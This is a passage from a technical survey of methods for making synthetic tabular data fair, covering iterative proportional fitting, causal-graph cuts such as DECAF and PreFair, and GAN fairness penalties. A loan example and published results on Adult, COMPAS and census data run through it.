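| Large COMPAS, race | 0.72 | 0.99, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.91 | 66%, 41%, 64% |

The algorithm took 40 seconds to process the large COMPAS table, which has 19 columns and about 140 billion possible records. An earlier optimisation method that Celis and colleagues tried could not handle a table this large. But the predictions were furthest from parity on this table, even though the training data were almost perfectly fair.

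The accuracy figures for Adult look better than they are, because a model that always predicts "no" is correct about 76% of the time. The unrepaired tree beat that by about four points and the maximum-entropy tree by about one.

### Parity, utility and realism

Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, make parity a strict requirement and add two more constraints to control what else changes:

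Parity: p(outcome, group) = f(outcome) × f(group)

Utility: p(outcome, other columns) = f(outcome, other columns)

Realism: p(group, other columns) = f(group, other columns)

In the loan example, parity requires 240 approvals in each group. Utility keeps the bank's 360 approvals among high savers and 120 among low savers. Realism keeps 300 high savers in A and 200 in B, which prevents the side effect of reweighing. Among the distributions that satisfy all three, Loukas and Chung choose the one with the smallest divergence from the real data.

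They find it by iterative proportional fitting, a method that dates from 1937. The algorithm starts from the real table and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply each record's share by f(outcome) × f(group) and divide by the current share of its group and outcome. This restores parity, and the first time round it is exactly reweighing.
2. Rescale the shares in the same way to restore utility.
3. Rescale them again to restore realism.

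Each step slightly upsets the constraints that the earlier steps restored, so the algorithm keeps cycling until the changes are negligible. On the loan table it goes as follows:

| Approval rate | A, high savings | A, low | B, high | B, low | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's records | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 24 points |
| After parity step | 71% | 21% | 71% | 29% | 0 |
| After utility step | 72% | 20% | 72% | 28% | 0.3 |
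| After realism step | 72% | 20% | 72% | 28% | 5.7 |
| After second cycle | 70% | 17% | 75% | 29% | 1.8 |
| Final solution | 69% | 16% | 76% | 29% | 0 |

The realism step doesn't change the four approval rates, but it returns the missing high savers to group A and removes the extra ones from group B, which reopens the gap in approval rates between the groups. In the final distribution, both groups have a 48% approval rate. The divergence from the bank's records is 0.039, slightly higher than with reweighing, because the extra constraints allow fewer distributions.

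The proof that the cycles converge compares the current table with any distribution that satisfies all three constraints. Each step reduces that distribution's divergence from the table by exactly the divergence between the new table and the old one. The total possible reduction is finite, so the steps must shrink towards zero. A similar argument shows that the end point is the closest solution.

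To avoid zeros, Loukas and Chung first take each combination of the other columns, including group, that occurs in the data and add a tiny count for every outcome. The repaired table can then contain an approval for a kind of applicant the bank always refused, but it still has no rows for kinds of applicants who never applied.

The last stage is to draw artificial records at random from the solution. Chance alone will produce a gap of around 3 points either way in a table of 1,000 loan records, and around 0.3 points in a table of 100,000. When privacy matters, Loukas and Chung also suggest starting the fitting from a uniform distribution instead of the real one, so that the result reveals less about detailed patterns in the original records.

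### The census experiment

Loukas and Chung tried the method on American census records from 1981 to 2013. The outcome was hourly pay in five ranges, the protected attributes were sex and race, and the other columns were age group, education and sector of work. In the 42,379 records from 1981, just under half of white men earned $20 an hour or less in 2010 dollars, compared with over 90% of Hispanic women.

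They created training and test sets by repeatedly resampling each year's records. They then used the repaired distribution itself as the model, with no separate classifier. For each group they averaged its predicted probabilities over the people in the test set:

average prediction for a group = sum over x of p(outcome | group, x) × share of the group's test members with columns x

With all three constraints, every group's average matched the overall pay distribution, apart from random variation. Parity alone, or parity with utility, left systematic gaps. The repaired distribution also predicted the relationship between pay and the other columns about as well as the unrepaired one.

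This success follows almost entirely from the constraints. Realism ensures that the repaired data have the same mix of people as the training set, and the test set is another sample of the same records, so averaging the repaired probabilities over that mix must reproduce the parity that the algorithm imposed. In the loan example, A's average is 0.6 × 69% + 0.4 × 16%, and B's is 0.4 × 76% + 0.6 × 29%, both of which come to 48%.

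A second experiment, on Adult, was a harder test because it used separate models. Loukas and Chung drew artificial datasets, trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) on them, and tested the forests on real data. Without a repair, the forests gave each of three disadvantaged groups a high-income rate below 80% of the rate for white men. Parity alone, which amounts to reweighing, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With all three constraints, the rates were about equal. Loukas and Chung do not specify whether they averaged the forests' probabilities or counted their yes-or-no predictions, and the two methods can give very different results.

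### Where the gap comes back

Loukas and Chung describe their method as a guarantee that unwanted bias is gone. For the loan table, the guarantee covers a model that uses each applicant's group as an input and is judged by its average score, and a gap returns if either condition changes.

A model trained on the repaired table with savings as its only input learns approval rates of 72% for high savers (360 of 500) and 24% for low savers (120 of 500). Among real applicants, that gives an average score of 52.8% for A and 43.2% for B, a gap of 9.6 points. The same model trained on the bank's original records would learn the same rates. For any table, the utility constraint preserves the whole relationship between the outcome and the unprotected columns, so the repair has no effect on a model that doesn't use the protected attribute as an input, apart from smoothing and sampling noise.

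Many models will be in that position. Kamiran and Calders want models to make decisions without using the protected attribute, partly because a lender may be legally accountable for treating similar people differently by group. The solution above treats similar people differently, since B's applicants score 7 to 13 points higher than A's applicants with equal savings.

A cut-off causes trouble even for models that do see the group:

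| Model | Gap in average score | Gap at 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on bank's records, sees group and savings | 24 points | 20 points |
| Trained on bank's records, sees savings only | 9.6 | 20 |
| Trained on repaired data, sees group and savings | 0 | 20 |
| Trained on repaired data, sees savings only | 9.6 | 20 |

All four models score every high saver above 50% and every low saver below it, so the repair has not changed a single decision.

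The guarantee would hold if the bank used each score as the probability of granting a loan, for example by lending to a random 69% of A's high savers. Most lenders instead rank applicants and approve those above a cutoff, so decisions based on the table are unfair even though the table itself is fair in the sense of the previous section.

### When the constraints contradict each other

Some tables have no solution. Suppose the loan records include postcodes, and everyone in A lives in the north of the city while everyone in B lives in the south. Utility requires 60% of northerners to be approved, as in the bank's records. Realism requires the northerners to be exactly the members of A. Together, these requirements keep A's approval rate at 60%, but parity requires 48%.

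Iterative proportional fitting does not converge in this case. The parity step lowers A's rate to 48% and the utility step raises it back to 60%, so each cycle ends with the bank's original table.

The constraints can conflict even when the proxy is imperfect. Suppose that 95% of A and 5% of B live in the north, and that approval depends only on group. The north then has 285 approved members of A and 9 approved members of B, and utility requires all 294 approvals to stay there. But parity allows A only 240 approvals in total, and only 25 members of B live in the north, so the north can have at most 265 approvals. In this example, the constraints conflict once slightly more than 90% of each group lives on its own side of the city.

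Loukas and Chung acknowledge in a footnote that the constraints can be too strict to satisfy. Yet their proof that a solution exists assumes that the real data already satisfy all three constraints, which is impossible if the data have a parity gap. Their Adult experiment avoided the problem by using only age group, education and type of employer. The full dataset has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex.

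A publisher who runs into this conflict has to relax a constraint. One option is to leave postcode out of the utility constraint, so that its link with approval can change. That amounts to deciding that postcode is not an admissible attribute.

### Changing the other columns as well

Some closest-distribution methods aim directly for fairness in the model's decisions. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is exactly fair, however false positives are weighted against false negatives. That weighting determines the classifier's cut-off, so fairness has to hold at every cut-off. They then look for the ideal distribution closest to the data.

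Suppose savings were an amount of money that followed a bell curve among the approved and the refused in each group. For equal opportunity, Sharma and colleagues show that the distribution is ideal only if three things match across the groups:

- the odds of approval
- the distance between the average savings of approved and refused applicants, in standard deviations
- the ratio of the spread of savings among the approved to the spread among the refused

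Reweighing addresses only one of the three conditions, the odds of approval, so it does not guarantee that the model will be fair. When all three hold, the best classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Sharma and colleagues can find the closest ideal distribution efficiently for bell curves and a few related shapes, but the general problem is intractable. Their guarantee also applies only to classifiers that take group membership as an input, and only on the altered distribution. It would not cover a bank's decisions about real applicants, whose savings have not been altered.

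## Cutting causal links in the generator

Reweighing and closest-distribution methods change how common each kind of record is. Another approach changes the process that produces the records. For example, if a generator sets approval based on group and savings, its operator can stop it from using group and leave the other steps unchanged.

### A generator that follows a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each column to every column it directly influences. The loan table needs three arrows: group → savings, group → approval and savings → approval. A column's parents are the columns with arrows into it, so approval has two parents and savings has one. Following the arrows from a column must never lead back to that column.

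The graph also gives an order for producing a record, with parents before children:

P(record) = P(group) × P(savings | group) × P(approval | group, savings)

Left alone, a generator that follows this formula reproduces the bank's 24-point gap, just as the decision-tree method does.

van Breugel and colleagues built DECAF, a GAN with a separate small network for each column. Each network receives the values of its column's parents and some random noise, and outputs a value for its own column. Training adjusts all these networks together against a single discriminator. It involves no fairness requirement, so the networks learn the bank's discrimination along with everything else.

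The program cuts arrows later, when the generator produces records. It gives the child's network a random value for the parent, drawn from the parent's overall distribution, but keeps the actual value in the record. An applicant in B still appears in the table as a member of B, with savings typical of B, but the approval network may receive "A" as the applicant's group. Approval therefore no longer depends directly on the applicant's actual group.

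### Which arrows to cut

The rule for choosing arrows relies on the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of columns that makes all the others useless for predicting it. In a causal graph, the boundary consists of the outcome's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Van Breugel and colleagues derive a set of cuts for each target:

- **No direct use:** cut any arrow between group and the outcome. If both have arrows into some third column, cut one of those arrows too, because a model could combine that column with group to work out the outcome.
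- **Demographic parity:** cut the outcome's link with every boundary column that is associated with group in the real population.
- **Conditional parity:** cut the link only if the column is still associated with group among people who match on the admissible attributes.

If the loan table included postcode and only savings were admissible, conditional parity would require cutting the arrows from group and postcode to approval. The arrow from savings would stay.

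Cutting the arrows that leave group is not enough for demographic parity when a model trained on the generated data is applied to real people. In the loan example, half of each generated group would then have high savings, and both groups would have the same approval rate. But real members of A would still have more savings, so the model would approve them more often. The cuts therefore have to separate the outcome from savings.

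The rule applies the earlier condition for parity in use, that the columns left in the outcome's boundary must carry no information about group in the real population. For conditional parity, the same must hold among people with the same admissible attributes.

This is enough because the best prediction depends only on the boundary columns; by definition, the others add nothing. The boundary columns have the same distribution in both groups of real people, so any score calculated from them does too.

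This guarantee is stronger than those in the previous section. It covers the whole distribution of scores, so it holds at every cut-off, and it applies whether or not the model uses group as an input. But it needs several assumptions:

- The graph is right about which columns are associated, and no unrecorded cause affects two of them.
- The generator has learned how each column depends on its parents.
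- The model is flexible enough, and has enough generated data, to find the best predictor.
- The columns relate to group among future applicants as they do in the records.

### The cuts on the loan table

| Approval rate | A, high savings | A, low | B, high | B, low | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's records | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 24 points |
| Arrow from group cut | 70% | 25% | 70% | 25% | 9 |
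| Arrows from group and savings cut | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |

After the arrow from group is cut, the approval network receives "A" half the time and "B" half the time for every applicant. High savers therefore have a 70% chance of approval, the average of 80% and 60%, and low savers have a 25% chance. The remaining 9-point gap comes from the difference in savings. At a 50% cut-off, a model's decisions have the same 20-point gap as before.

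The substitute can be fixed rather than random. If the network always received "A", everyone would get A's approval rates, so the choice of substitute determines which group's treatment becomes the standard.

Parity also requires cutting the arrow from savings, which makes approval random, with a 47.5% chance for every applicant. The best possible model then gives everyone the same score. At a 50% cut-off it refuses all applicants, which satisfies parity but makes the model useless.

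Even the equality can easily fail when data is limited. In a generated table of 1,000 records, chance alone will more often than not raise the approval rate to 50% or more in at least one of the four combinations of group and savings. A flexible model could then approve only that combination. If it were A's high savers, the model would approve 60% of A and nobody in B.

### DECAF's results on Adult

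Some predictive information can remain in a larger table after the parity cut. Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the Adult income data and measured the gap between men and women.

| Training data | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| DECAF, nothing cut | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| DECAF, direct arrow cut | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| DECAF, cut for parity | 0.001 | 0.672 |

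The uncut DECAF data are the right baseline for the cuts because they already include whatever the GAN itself loses. Compared with that baseline, the direct cut removed almost three-quarters of the gap and lowered AUC by only 0.016. The parity cut removed essentially all of the gap but lowered AUC by 0.109, well over a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* tried to repeat this work from incomplete code and had to rewrite or add large sections. It reproduced most of the predictive performance results for Adult. Its fairness results generally matched the original, but the numbers were not comparable. It could not reproduce a second experiment with planted bias, though it had changed the set-up considerably. The direction of DECAF's results on Adult is therefore easier to trust than their exact size.

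### Private generators without a causal graph

DECAF needs a causal graph in advance and offers no formal privacy protection. MST, the count-based private generator from the first section, builds its own graph, a tree that links strongly related columns. The links have no direction and need not represent causes.

*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) adapts the idea to MST by requiring every path between a protected column and the outcome to pass through an admissible column. MST fills in a record by moving outward along the tree from a starting column, so this rule blocks the forbidden influence whichever column it starts from. In the generated data, the outcome is independent of the protected columns among records that match on the admissible ones.

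On the loan table, with savings admissible, PreFair rejects MST's link between group and approval and builds the chain group – savings – approval instead. The generator then counts approvals by savings alone, which gives 72% for high savers and 24% for low savers. This is the same as the earlier repair to parity at equal savings, with a gap of 9.6 points. (DECAF's 70% and 25% differ slightly because its substitute is "A" half the time, whereas 60% of real high savers belong to A.)

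Many trees may satisfy the rule in a larger table, and the best one keeps the strongest relationships. Pujol and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even without privacy noise, so no known algorithm can find it quickly for every large table. They offer an exhaustive search and a much faster greedy method, which picks strong links one at a time but lets the outcome link only to admissible columns or other outcomes. In their small example, the greedy method finds a tree with a total strength of 24, compared with 30 for the best fair tree.

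The greedy method nevertheless works better in practice. The exhaustive search has to measure every pair of columns, so it divides the privacy allowance, ε, among many measurements, which makes each one noisier. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 10, the exhaustive search's error on pairs of columns was up to 60% higher than MST's.

Pujol and colleagues trained models on the generated data and tested them on the real records. On COMPAS at ε = 1, the greedy method reduced a neural network's parity gap from 0.25 with MST to 0.075. That is 30% of the MST gap, though the paper's summary table lists 66%. The detailed figures are medians over ten runs, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The network's accuracy on COMPAS fell to 86% of its level with MST. On Adult, 64% of the gap remained and accuracy barely changed, though accuracy is a weak measure on that dataset.

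The greedy rule can discard useful links because it bans every link between the outcome and an inadmissible column, even if the column has no connection to the protected attribute. Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026), in *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, instead check each candidate link as the tree grows and reject only those that would complete a forbidden path. Compared with PreFair, their method raised AUC by 0.04 to 0.10 on four of five datasets and made no difference on Adult. Both methods removed a similar amount of the conditional dependence between the protected attribute and the outcome in the generated data.

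Some of the extra AUC may come from proxies. Suppose the loan table includes postcode and the tree is group – savings – approval – postcode. The only path from group to approval passes through savings, so the tree obeys the rule. But a model trained on the generated data will use postcode to predict approval. Real postcodes may differ by group even among people with equal savings, and the model's predictions would then be unfair even though the generated table was fair. PreFair's greedy method avoids this problem when there is a single outcome, because approval can link only to savings.

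### Nine generators compared

In September 2026, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock published a much broader test of the approach, *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*. They tested whether the cuts work only in DECAF's GAN or in any generator whose graph has links to remove.

The researchers applied the cuts to nine generators: three count-based ones (MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn), four GANs including DECAF, and two diffusion models of their own. For the GANs and diffusion models, they drew a causal graph by hand for each dataset and used a separate network for each column. The count-based generators built their own undirected graphs, and the researchers blocked forbidden paths during construction.

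Six of the nine generators were private and ran at three values of ε, while the other three ran without privacy noise, giving 21 versions. Each version ran without any cuts and with the cuts for each of the three targets. Golob and colleagues repeated this with three choices of protected and admissible columns, five random seeds and two datasets, Adult and COMPAS, for a total of 2,520 runs.

Random variation between seeds was about as large as the effects of the cuts, so the researchers compared each run with a cut to a run that had the same dataset, generator, privacy level, column choices and seed, but no cut. They trained classifiers on the generated data, tested them on data from real people, and recorded the largest parity gap for any protected attribute.

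The table shows the averages for random forests, with the private generators at ε = 10.

| Family | Cut | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | None | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| | Direct | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.192 | 0.666 |
| | Conditional | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| | Parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| GAN | None | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
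| | Direct | 0.144 | 0.762 | 0.216 | 0.649 |
| | Conditional | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| | Parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
| Diffusion | None | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| | Direct | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.156 | 0.633 |
| | Conditional | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| | Parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |

The conditional and parity cuts reduced the average gap in every family on both datasets, so the approach isn't limited to DECAF. In theory, the parity cut should remove the most and the direct cut the least. Golob and colleagues report this order in five of the six combinations of family and dataset, but the averages in the table follow it in only four, because on COMPAS the direct cut did slightly better than the conditional cut for both GANs and diffusion models. Those differences are well within the margin of error.

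The direct cut did almost nothing on Adult. The average reduction was between 0.001 and 0.020, and the margin of error included zero in every family. The original DECAF paper reported a drop from 0.198 to 0.054 for the same kind of cut, but the two experiments differ in their graphs, classifiers and protected columns. The newer result is easier to explain. Adult's relationship column is a strong proxy for sex, so removing the direct arrow should leave most of the gap. Golob and colleagues also describe 15 matched pairs on Adult in which the count-based generators had never linked the protected columns directly to income, so there was nothing for the direct cut to remove.

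### Small gaps in data that predict nothing

Golob and colleagues present their diffusion models as the fairest family. After the parity cut, the average gap across the two datasets was 0.081 for diffusion models, 0.089 for GANs and 0.136 for count-based generators.

The AUC figures undermine this ranking. On Adult, models trained on the parity-cut diffusion data had an AUC of 0.493, slightly worse than guessing, and those trained on the GAN data had 0.535. Like the loan table with both arrows cut, these datasets have small gaps because they no longer predict the outcome. To avoid counting useless data as fair, the researchers excluded generators whose data gave an AUC of 0.6 or less, but they applied this filter only to the runs without cuts.

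Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so a model that has learned nothing will tend to predict "no" for almost everyone, which automatically closes the gap. COMPAS outcomes are closer to evenly split, and there the parity-cut diffusion data lost nearly all their predictive value (AUC 0.515) but still left a gap of 0.137. Small random differences may have pushed a whole group across the cut-off, as in the loan example.

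It is fairer to compare data with similar predictive value. On Adult, diffusion models with the conditional cut had an AUC of 0.622 and a gap of 0.039. Count-based generators with the parity cut had a similar AUC of 0.640 but a much larger gap of 0.103. The diffusion models therefore have an advantage on Adult, but it nearly disappears on COMPAS, where diffusion models with a direct cut (AUC 0.633, gap 0.156) did only slightly better than count-based generators with a parity cut (0.626 and 0.168).

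Count-based generators probably keep more of the gap because of a proxy, the same problem that postcode caused above. Their parity cut separates sex from income in the generated data, but income can remain linked to the relationship column. A model trained on the data will use that link, and among real people the relationship column indicates sex. Golob and colleagues instead attribute the larger remaining gap to the count-based graphs having fewer forbidden links to cut.

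A publisher who checked only standard fidelity scores would miss the lost information. Golob and colleagues measured how much the statistics for pairs of columns differed from the real ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Without cuts, MST scored 0.047 on Adult, their diffusion model 0.103 and DECAF 0.597. The parity cut changed the average score by only 0.004. Most pairs don't include the outcome, so the average hardly changes when the outcome becomes noise.

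### Cost per link and privacy

For the conditional target on Adult, the hand-drawn graphs also required more links to be cut, four compared with an average of 2.8 for the count-based graphs. Each cut reduced the gap by about 0.03 in both kinds of graph but lowered AUC by an average of 0.033 in the hand-drawn graphs and 0.014 in the count-based ones.

Golob and colleagues attribute the worse results of DECAF and the diffusion models to when they cut arrows. These generators cut them after training, so a network may receive combinations of values that never occurred in the training data. For example, if "female" replaces a husband's sex, the income network has to produce an income for a female husband. Count-based generators avoid this problem because they leave out the forbidden pair before fitting. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing, because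 the two kinds of generator also used different graphs.

If the links are cut after training, a publisher can train one private generator and produce a separate table for each target without using more of the privacy allowance, because the program doesn't need to read the real records again. A count-based generator has to build a new graph for each target, which uses more of the allowance.

Tighter privacy did not weaken the cuts. Across the six private generators, the average gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 after the conditional cut and between 0.08 and 0.12 after the parity cut, whether ε was 1 (strict privacy), 10 or 1,000 (almost no protection). This is as expected, because noise in the measurements can't restore a link that the generator isn't allowed to use. The averages include a private GAN that often gave every record the same outcome, which leaves no gap to remove.

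### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

A mistake in a hand-drawn graph can hide the problem it causes. Suppose that 95% of A and 5% of B live in the north of the city, and that the bank approves 60% of northerners and 36% of southerners, whatever their group. If someone who thinks postcode is harmless draws an arrow from postcode to approval but none between group and postcode, the graph has no path from group to approval, so the parity rule cuts nothing.

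The generator also produces group and postcode independently, so the generated table shows no approval gap between groups. A model trained on it still learns the two postcodes' different approval rates. Among real applicants, its average score is 58.8% for A and 37.2% for B. With a 50% cut-off, it approves 95% of A and 5% of B.

Anyone with the real records can catch this mistake by checking whether group and postcode are associated. The direction of an arrow is much harder to check, but it often matters less. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that the parity and no-direct-use criteria depend on which columns are associated, so a graph with some arrows reversed can still lead to the right cuts.

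Hidden common causes are a bigger problem. Suppose the loan table records which branch handled each application. An applicant's family origins influence both their ethnic group and where the family settled, and therefore which branch they use. Group and branch are associated even though neither influences the other. If the table doesn't record family origins, a graph of the remaining columns may have no arrow between group and branch. A program that cuts only the paths leading out of group would leave the link from branch to approval in place.

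Van Breugel and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A publisher can test the parity condition without relying on the causal graph by training a model to predict group membership from the columns still linked to the outcome. If the model does better than guessing on real records, the guarantee does not hold.

Missing columns also change what the direct arrow represents. If the bank considered income but the table leaves it out, some of the 20-point gap between high savers in A and B may be due to income. Cutting the arrow from group to approval would then remove the effect of income as well as the bank's prejudice, and we couldn't tell from the data how much of each had been removed.

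### Who decides the graph

Golob and colleagues drew their graphs from their own knowledge of the subject, which is common practice in this field. They used only one graph for each dataset, so their 2,520 runs don't measure how much the results depend on the choice of graph.

Researchers also disagree about which columns are admissible. For COMPAS, Pujol and colleagues allow the number of prior offences to explain racial differences in rearrest. Ghahramanpour and Milani class prior offences as inadmissible and allow only age. Golob and colleagues treat age as a protected attribute in one of the three versions they tested. A repair described only as "conditional parity on COMPAS" could therefore keep the influence of prior offences and remove that of age, or do the opposite.

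When a publisher cuts a causal link inside the generator, users of the table cannot undo the cut. Golob and colleagues consider this an advantage, but a user who thinks the link was legitimate cannot restore it without the original records.

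## Fairness penalties in training and corrections at sampling

A publisher who cannot draw a reliable causal graph can still measure the gap between groups in the generated records and reduce it. The publisher can add a penalty to the generator's training, so that unfair output counts as an error alongside unrealistic output, or train an ordinary generator and correct the records as it produces them.

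### A second discriminator

The penalty approach goes back to FairGAN, which Xu, Yuan, Zhang and Wu introduced in 2018. It adds a second discriminator to the usual GAN, which receives a generated record without its group column and guesses the group. Training improves these guesses and also adjusts the generator to make them fail:

min over G, max over D₁ and D₂ of: V₁ + λV₂

V₂ = E[log D₂(x, y) | group A] + E[log(1 − D₂(x, y)) | group B]

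V₁ is the usual adversarial objective, in which a discriminator is trained to distinguish real records from generated ones. In V₂, y is a generated record's outcome, x is its other columns, and D₂ is the estimated probability that the record belongs to A. The weight given to fairness is λ.

Xu and colleagues also work out what the generator minimises when both discriminators are perfect. Apart from a constant, it is:

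2 × JSD(real records, generated records) + 2λ × JSD(generated A, generated B)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. If the real groups differ, the two terms can't both be zero, so even perfect training ends in a compromise between them. With λ at 1, the gap between men and women in the Adult dataset fell from 19.9 points in the real records to 4.1 in the generated ones.

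The second discriminator penalises every difference between the groups, including differences in columns that some might consider admissible. In the loan example, it would push the savings of A and B closer together, as well as their approvals. Xu and colleagues checked this on Adult by using a classifier to predict sex from the other columns. The classifier's error rate, averaged over men and women, was 15% on real records and 39% on FairGAN's, compared with 50% for guessing.

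They argue that a model trained on such data will treat real men and women equally, because the generated columns no longer indicate sex. The argument fails on the loan table because approval can still depend on savings, and real members of group A have more savings. Cutting only the arrows that lead out of the group variable fails for the same reason.

### A penalty on outcomes

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, replaced the second discriminator with a direct penalty on the parity gap. Their single remaining discriminator is a critic, which gives each record a realism score instead of a probability and makes training more stable. In the first phase of training, the generator learns only to produce realistic records. In the second, it minimises this loss:

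loss = −(average critic score) + λ × [P(Y = 1 | group A) − P(Y = 1 | group B)]

Both rates come from a batch of generated records, and A is the group with more favourable outcomes. For the loan table, the penalty starts at 0.24λ. The formula doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so the loss keeps falling as B's approval rate rises above A's. If B's rate were 20 percentage points higher, the penalty would be −0.2λ, which is a reward. Only the critic's low scores for unrealistic records limit this overshoot.

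Rajabi and Garibay trained decision trees on the generated data and tested them on real records. The table also includes data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and a survey of American law students.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Gap in real data | Gap in generated data | Gap in predictions | Accuracy: trained on real, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 82%, 77% |
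| Bank Marketing, age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 88%, 85% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 | 90%, 86% |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 85%, 85% |

On COMPAS, the gap almost disappeared from the data but came back in the predictions. Rajabi and Garibay attribute this to a proxy, the column for the defendant's level of supervision. It correlates at 0.76 with the tool's own risk score, which they used as the outcome, and the penalty does nothing about that column.

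The small gap in the COMPAS data is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.102, so some runs must have missed parity by a wide margin, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. The weight also needed tuning for each dataset, ranging from 0.5 on Adult to 2.5 on the law school data.

### A penalty on predictions

Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues (2026), in *FairFinGAN*, kept the two phases but moved the penalty from the generated outcomes to a model's predictions. They first train a classifier, H, on the real records. In the second phase, H scores every generated record, and the generator minimises:

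loss = −(average critic score) + λ × | average H in group A − average H in group B |

A second version aims at equalised odds, which means equal opportunity plus equal rates of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome was unfavourable. Its penalty makes the same comparison separately for each generated outcome y:

λ × sum over y = 0 and 1 of | average H in A with outcome y − average H in B with outcome y |

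Neither penalty acts on the parity gap in the data. On the loan table, H would give an average score of 60% to A and 36% to B. If the generator gave every member of B high savings, B's average would also be 60% and the parity penalty would be zero, even if only 36% of B were approved in the generated table. The critic would mark down a table with so many high savers, but the penalty doesn't require the approvals to change. On the Dutch census, the gap in the data was 0.299 before the repair, and 0.292 and 0.287 after the two versions of the repair.

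Le Quy and colleagues compared both versions with TabFairGAN and with CTGAN, an ordinary GAN for tables that has no fairness term. The next table shows the gap in a decision tree's predictions. A change of sign from the first column means the gap reversed.

| Dataset, protected attribute | Original | CTGAN | TabFairGAN | FairFinGAN, parity | FairFinGAN, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.199 | 0.144 | 0.027 | 0.132 | 0.190 |
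| Adult, race | 0.088 | 0.050 | −0.752 | −0.578 | 0.009 |
| Credit card, sex | 0.038 | −0.023 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Credit card, age | −0.073 | 0.029 | −0.078 | −0.067 | −0.140 |
| Credit scoring, sex | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.064 | −0.053 | −0.001 |
| Credit scoring, age | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.022 | 0.027 | −0.052 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

For race on the Adult dataset, TabFairGAN and the parity version of FairFinGAN turned a gap of 9 points into gaps of 75 and 58 points in the other direction. A signed penalty like TabFairGAN's encourages such reversals. FairFinGAN's penalty uses an absolute value, but it applies to H's scores, so it doesn't stop the generated outcomes from overshooting.

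On the Dutch census, the gap and accuracy were as follows:

| Model | Original | CTGAN | TabFairGAN | FairFinGAN, parity | FairFinGAN, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.357, 80% | 0.275, 80% | 0.360, 77% | 0.181, 61% | 0.334, 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.325, 82% | 0.236, 81% | 0.305, 79% | −0.002, 49% | 0.288, 87% |
| Decision tree | 0.336, 82% | 0.245, 80% | 0.289, 79% | 0.138, 65% | 0.296, 86% |
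| Logistic regression | 0.327, 82% | 0.216, 82% | 0.257, 73% | 0.120, 76% | 0.248, 84% |

The parity version halved the neural network's gap, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. Nearest neighbours reached parity by predicting no better than chance. TabFairGAN did not reduce the neural network's gap. CTGAN without repair had a smaller gap than TabFairGAN and the equalised-odds version for all four models, and lost almost no accuracy.

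These figures probably come from models that Le Quy and colleagues both trained and tested on generated records. On CTGAN's version of German Credit, a logistic regression that gave everyone the same prediction was 81% accurate. It could not have scored 81% on the real customers, because only 70% of them have good credit. Testing on generated records would also explain why the equalised-odds version appeared to improve on the original Dutch data, since its records may be easier to predict. The table doesn't show how the models would treat real applicants.

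### Penalties for other targets

A penalty can also allow for admissible attributes without a causal graph. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, train two extra networks to predict the generated outcome. One receives only the admissible columns, and the other also receives the group. The penalty is:

λ × | prediction error with group − prediction error without group |

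If knowing a person's group improves the prediction, the outcome still depends on group among people with the same admissible attributes. If savings is admissible in the loan table, the penalty would fall to zero once A and B had equal approval rates at each savings level, even if the 9.6-point gap due to savings remained. A publisher can add one penalty for each pair of outcome and protected attribute.

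Abroshan and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap that a trained model can have. If the generated data have a parity gap of δ and the model is wrong about a share ε of the generated records, then on those records:

gap in predictions ≤ δ + ε × [1 / P(group A) + 1 / P(group B)]

With two groups of equal size, the bracket equals 4. The closest fair version of the loan table has no gap, but the best model for it misclassifies 26% of applicants, so the limit is 104 points, which rules out no possible gap. Guaranteeing a gap below 10 points would require an error rate below 2.5%. For real applicants, the limit has another term that grows with the difference between the generated and real distributions.

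### Choosing groups at sampling

The remaining methods do not change the training loss. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that later papers call FairTabDDPM. It has no fairness penalty, although some of those papers list it among the penalty methods. Its diffusion model learns to generate records for a given outcome and group, and the method corrects bias by choosing which outcomes and groups to request during sampling.

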